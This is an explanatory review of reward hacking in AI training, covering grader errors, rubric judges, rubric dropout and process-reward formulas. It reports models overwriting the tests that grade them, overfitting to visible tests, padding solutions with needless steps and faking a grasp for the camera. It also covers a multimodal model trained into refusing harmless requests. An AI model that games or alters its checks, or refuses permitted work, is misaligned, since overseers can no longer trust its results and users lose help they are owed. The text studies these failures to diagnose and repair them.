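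*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. In one, using 80 times as many tests for a well-known set of programming problems lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. Extra tests can also be wrong. When language models wrote tests to repair a benchmark, 61.9% of those tests rejected the known correct solution.

More tests of the same kind don't help if the program treats the visible tests as special cases. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this visible-test overfitting. In one case, a coding agent working on the date library Carbon wrote a branch of code around a configuration from the visible tests. *SpecBench* (2026) measures such failures by the difference in pass rates between visible tests, which cover features one at a time, and hidden tests, which combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check filtering,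 joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test needs all three in one query. The difference can overstate exploitation, because combining features is harder even for a program written in good faith.

### Random and exploitable grading errors

Suppose a grader accepts a share ρ₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₋ of correct ones, at random. A wrong answer then earns ρ₊ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ₋. The difference is

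J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

Common training methods compare several answers to the same prompt, so only this difference matters. If J is positive, training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduces J to 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. Another model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, so the theory isn't reliable for every model.

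Errors that depend on a feature of the answer are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues made a grader accept any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the grader instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much extra reward the feature earned, multiplied by how often the model produced it before training.

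This is wrong mode selection with a program as the grader. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They also find that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error, so a remedy for random errors may be untested against exploitable ones.

### When the environment has a loophole

*AI Finds A Way* distinguishes flawed rewards from environments that allow too much. An exploit in the game StarCraft II is an example of a flawed reward, because the reward counted the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again.

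In the second, the agents learned to run outside the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well, so the reward rose. The researchers changed the boundary rules to stop the handover. *AI Finds A Way* notes that it would have classed the same behavior as a flaw in the reward if they had penalized the handover instead. In a hide-and-seek game, agents escaped by running away forever, and the researchers both added walls and penalized leaving the play area.

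The distinction is therefore mainly about where to make the fix. It is still useful, because a developer who looks only at the reward may never consider closing the loophole.

For coding agents, the most serious loophole is write access to the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a small model that could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The model eventually exploited this 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of problems. But models don't always exploit such access. In another study, only two of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to overwrite their tests.

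### When people approve of what only looks right

A different fault occurred in a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which a robotic hand only appeared to grasp a ball. According to *AI Finds A Way*, people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. All the clips were shot from one camera angle, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball.

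Let h(y) be the score that a perfect reward model of the annotators' choices would give. The error then has two parts:

r̂ − r = (r̂ − h) + (h − r)

More comparisons, larger reward models and ensembles can all reduce the first part but not the second, because the second is a difference between the labels and what the developer wants.

Suppose the robot visibly fails in 90% of attempts, fakes a grasp in 9% and really grasps the object in 1%. Annotators can't tell real grasps from fake ones, so they score both 1 and visible failures 0. With λ = 0.1, training against a perfect model of these labels almost eliminates the visible failures. Real and fake grasps earn the same reward, so their ratio doesn't change, and the robot ends up faking 90% of attempts and succeeding in 10%. Annotators approve of nearly every attempt, but true success can't rise any further. If fakes look slightly better on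 camera and score 1.2, only 1.5% of attempts are real grasps after training.

This is wrong mode selection, judged by where the probability went. But the usual remedy, collecting more comparisons between the two modes, would fail because the annotators would repeat their mistake. The researchers instead added visual cues that helped people judge depth.

### Two ways a rubric can fail

A rubric is a list of criteria for answers to a particular prompt, such as that the answer names a drug's main side effect. A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The judge may give credit that an answer doesn't deserve, or the list may leave out something important.

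In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two faults separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Three stronger models then checked the criteria that each judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. In the medical runs, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

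Using the strong judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

A better judge repaired one failure and not the other, which is half of a crossover. The other half would be a run that kept the weak judge and added the missing criteria. The evidence also depends on the judges that worked without a rubric, and they may have their own biases, such as a preference for short answers.

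*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces another way to separate causes, a testbed in which researchers inject known biases into a rubric judge and observe how they trigger hacking. Because they know the cause in advance, they can check whether a diagnosis is correct.

### What dropping criteria changed

*Rubric Dropout* tests a simple remedy, which is to drop a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a prompt. Without dropout, gold scores peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's gold scores on questions from outside its training data, with and without dropout.

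| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline and had little effect on the peak. On science questions, gold reward fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who could recognize the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout. Late in training, the medical score was slightly lower with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what matters. Each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

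The mathematics suggests why the method only slows the decline. An answer's advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average for its group. Before training standardizes the advantages, dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies every expected advantage by 1 − f and adds a variance of

f(1 − f)·Σ(w·δ)²

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is how far the answer's mark on it exceeds the group average. Take f = 0.5 and an answer that leads its group by 1 point. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If it comes equally from ten criteria, the figure is 0.16. Exploiting a single criterion therefore becomes a less reliable way to earn reward, but it still pays on average.

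Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers did worse than doing nothing, with a late medical score of 27.0%. These may be the criteria the model is learning to exploit. All of these runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their weak judge, so a better judge might have prevented much of the decline.

### One reward model and two opposite exploits

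A reward formula can be at fault even when the model that supplies its inputs stays the same. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics with a reward model that judges each step of a solution. One formula gave 40% of the reward for the share of correct steps and 60% for the overall verdict. Under this formula, a four-step solution with one wrong step earns 0.30 for its steps. Splitting the three correct steps into 19 raises this to 0.38 without improving the solution, and the language model learned to write unnecessary steps.

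Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, which led the language model to put its whole solution into a single step. The same reward model judged the steps in both cases, so the exploits were opposite because the formulas differed.

In a third exploit, the language model ended its answer with an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the reward model graded that problem instead. Training reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Strict rules on the format of answers prevented the exploit.

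### Does training create failures or amplify them?

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* divides failures in models that handle images and text into three kinds. Decision hacking means making the wrong choice between answering and refusing. Evidence hacking means mentioning objects in an image to earn credit without using them in the answer. Reward-form hacking means repeating a high-scoring template whatever the input.

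The first kind resulted from the reward values. On risky requests, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. On harmless requests, refusing lost 1.5 points and answering earned 1.5. A model unsure whether a request is risky therefore earns more by refusing whenever the chance of risk exceeds one third. In the main training set, 36% of requests were risky, so a model unable to tell them apart would earn more by always refusing than by always answering. A penalty on every word further favored short refusals. The researchers created this imbalance deliberately, and the program calculated the reward correctly.

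With this reward, a judge classed 42.6% of the smallest model's answers as hacking. A revised reward that also compared answers with a reference reduced this to 25.5%. Adding points for words that matched objects in the image raised it to 27.7%. The increase is small, but it occurred at all four model sizes.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking* claims that training creates new failures instead of only inheriting them. Its evidence is that hacking was more common when the trained model's answer earned a higher reward than the starting model's answer to the same prompt. But the judge applied the hacking label only to the trained model's answers, so this comparison can't show which failures are new. Suppose a model needlessly refuses 40 of 100 requests both before and after training, and its refusals become shorter. The reward rises on all 40 refusals and on 30 of the 60 good answers. Hacking then makes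 up 40% of all answers and 57% of those with a higher reward, even though training created no new failures.

A second comparison is more convincing, because a judge scored answers from before and after training. Training clearly did harm, since the smallest model's average score fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale and 54.9% of the largest model's answers got worse. But to count new failures, researchers would need to apply the hacking label to the starting model's answers too. Even then, a new refusal on one prompt could come from training amplifying a habit the starting model already had.

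### Which failures need another category

*EvalSafetyGap* lists four mechanisms, from exploiting a learned reward to manipulating the execution environment, and argues that researchers should not pool them into one rate. If two systems each exploited their rewards in 10% of tasks, one by padding its answers and the other by overwriting tests, they would need different repairs. *EvalSafetyGap* asks researchers to report whether a system could inspect its tests and whether the behavior persists after the loophole is closed. It also treats the four Goodhart effects as candidate explanations, which researchers can confirm only with evidence of the mechanism itself.

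Some cases outside ordinary chatbot training fit the three modes well. *AI Finds A Way* describes a language model that a team at OpenAI trained to write positive text, and that steered every story toward a wedding party. This is probably wrong mode selection, with the reward model overrating weddings relative to other happy events. In another case, a search for prompts that provoke unsafe answers found text so strange that the evaluator misclassified safe answers as unsafe. The researchers attributed this to out-of-distribution error and switched to a judge that compares answers.

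Other cases need a category for what went wrong outside the reward model:

| Case | Category | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that all end in weddings | Wrong mode selection | Compare weddings with other happy events |
| Strange prompts that mislead an evaluator | Out-of-distribution reward error | Use a judge that is reliable on such text |
| Points that favor refusal, rewards for extra steps, missing criteria | Wrong specification | Rewrite the formula or the rubric |
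| A grasp that only looks real | Gap between labels and intent | Give annotators better information |
| Units that leave the area of control | Environment loophole | Enforce the intended boundary |
| Overwritten tests | Manipulation of the grader | Remove write access |

None of these cases clearly shows within-mode exploitation, perhaps because people notice and record a repeated trick more easily than scattered errors among similar answers.

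The algebra for movement between modes still works for the last four rows, since a fake grasp or an overwritten test can count as a mode, but the remedy changes. Averaging several graders would not help if they all relied on the same altered test results, and a more accurate model of the labels would reproduce the annotators' mistake more closely.

Showing that manipulation was deliberate requires further evidence, because trial and error can reinforce an action that changes the grader even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone. Removing write access to the grader works in either case, but a system that plans to get around its grader may look for another way.
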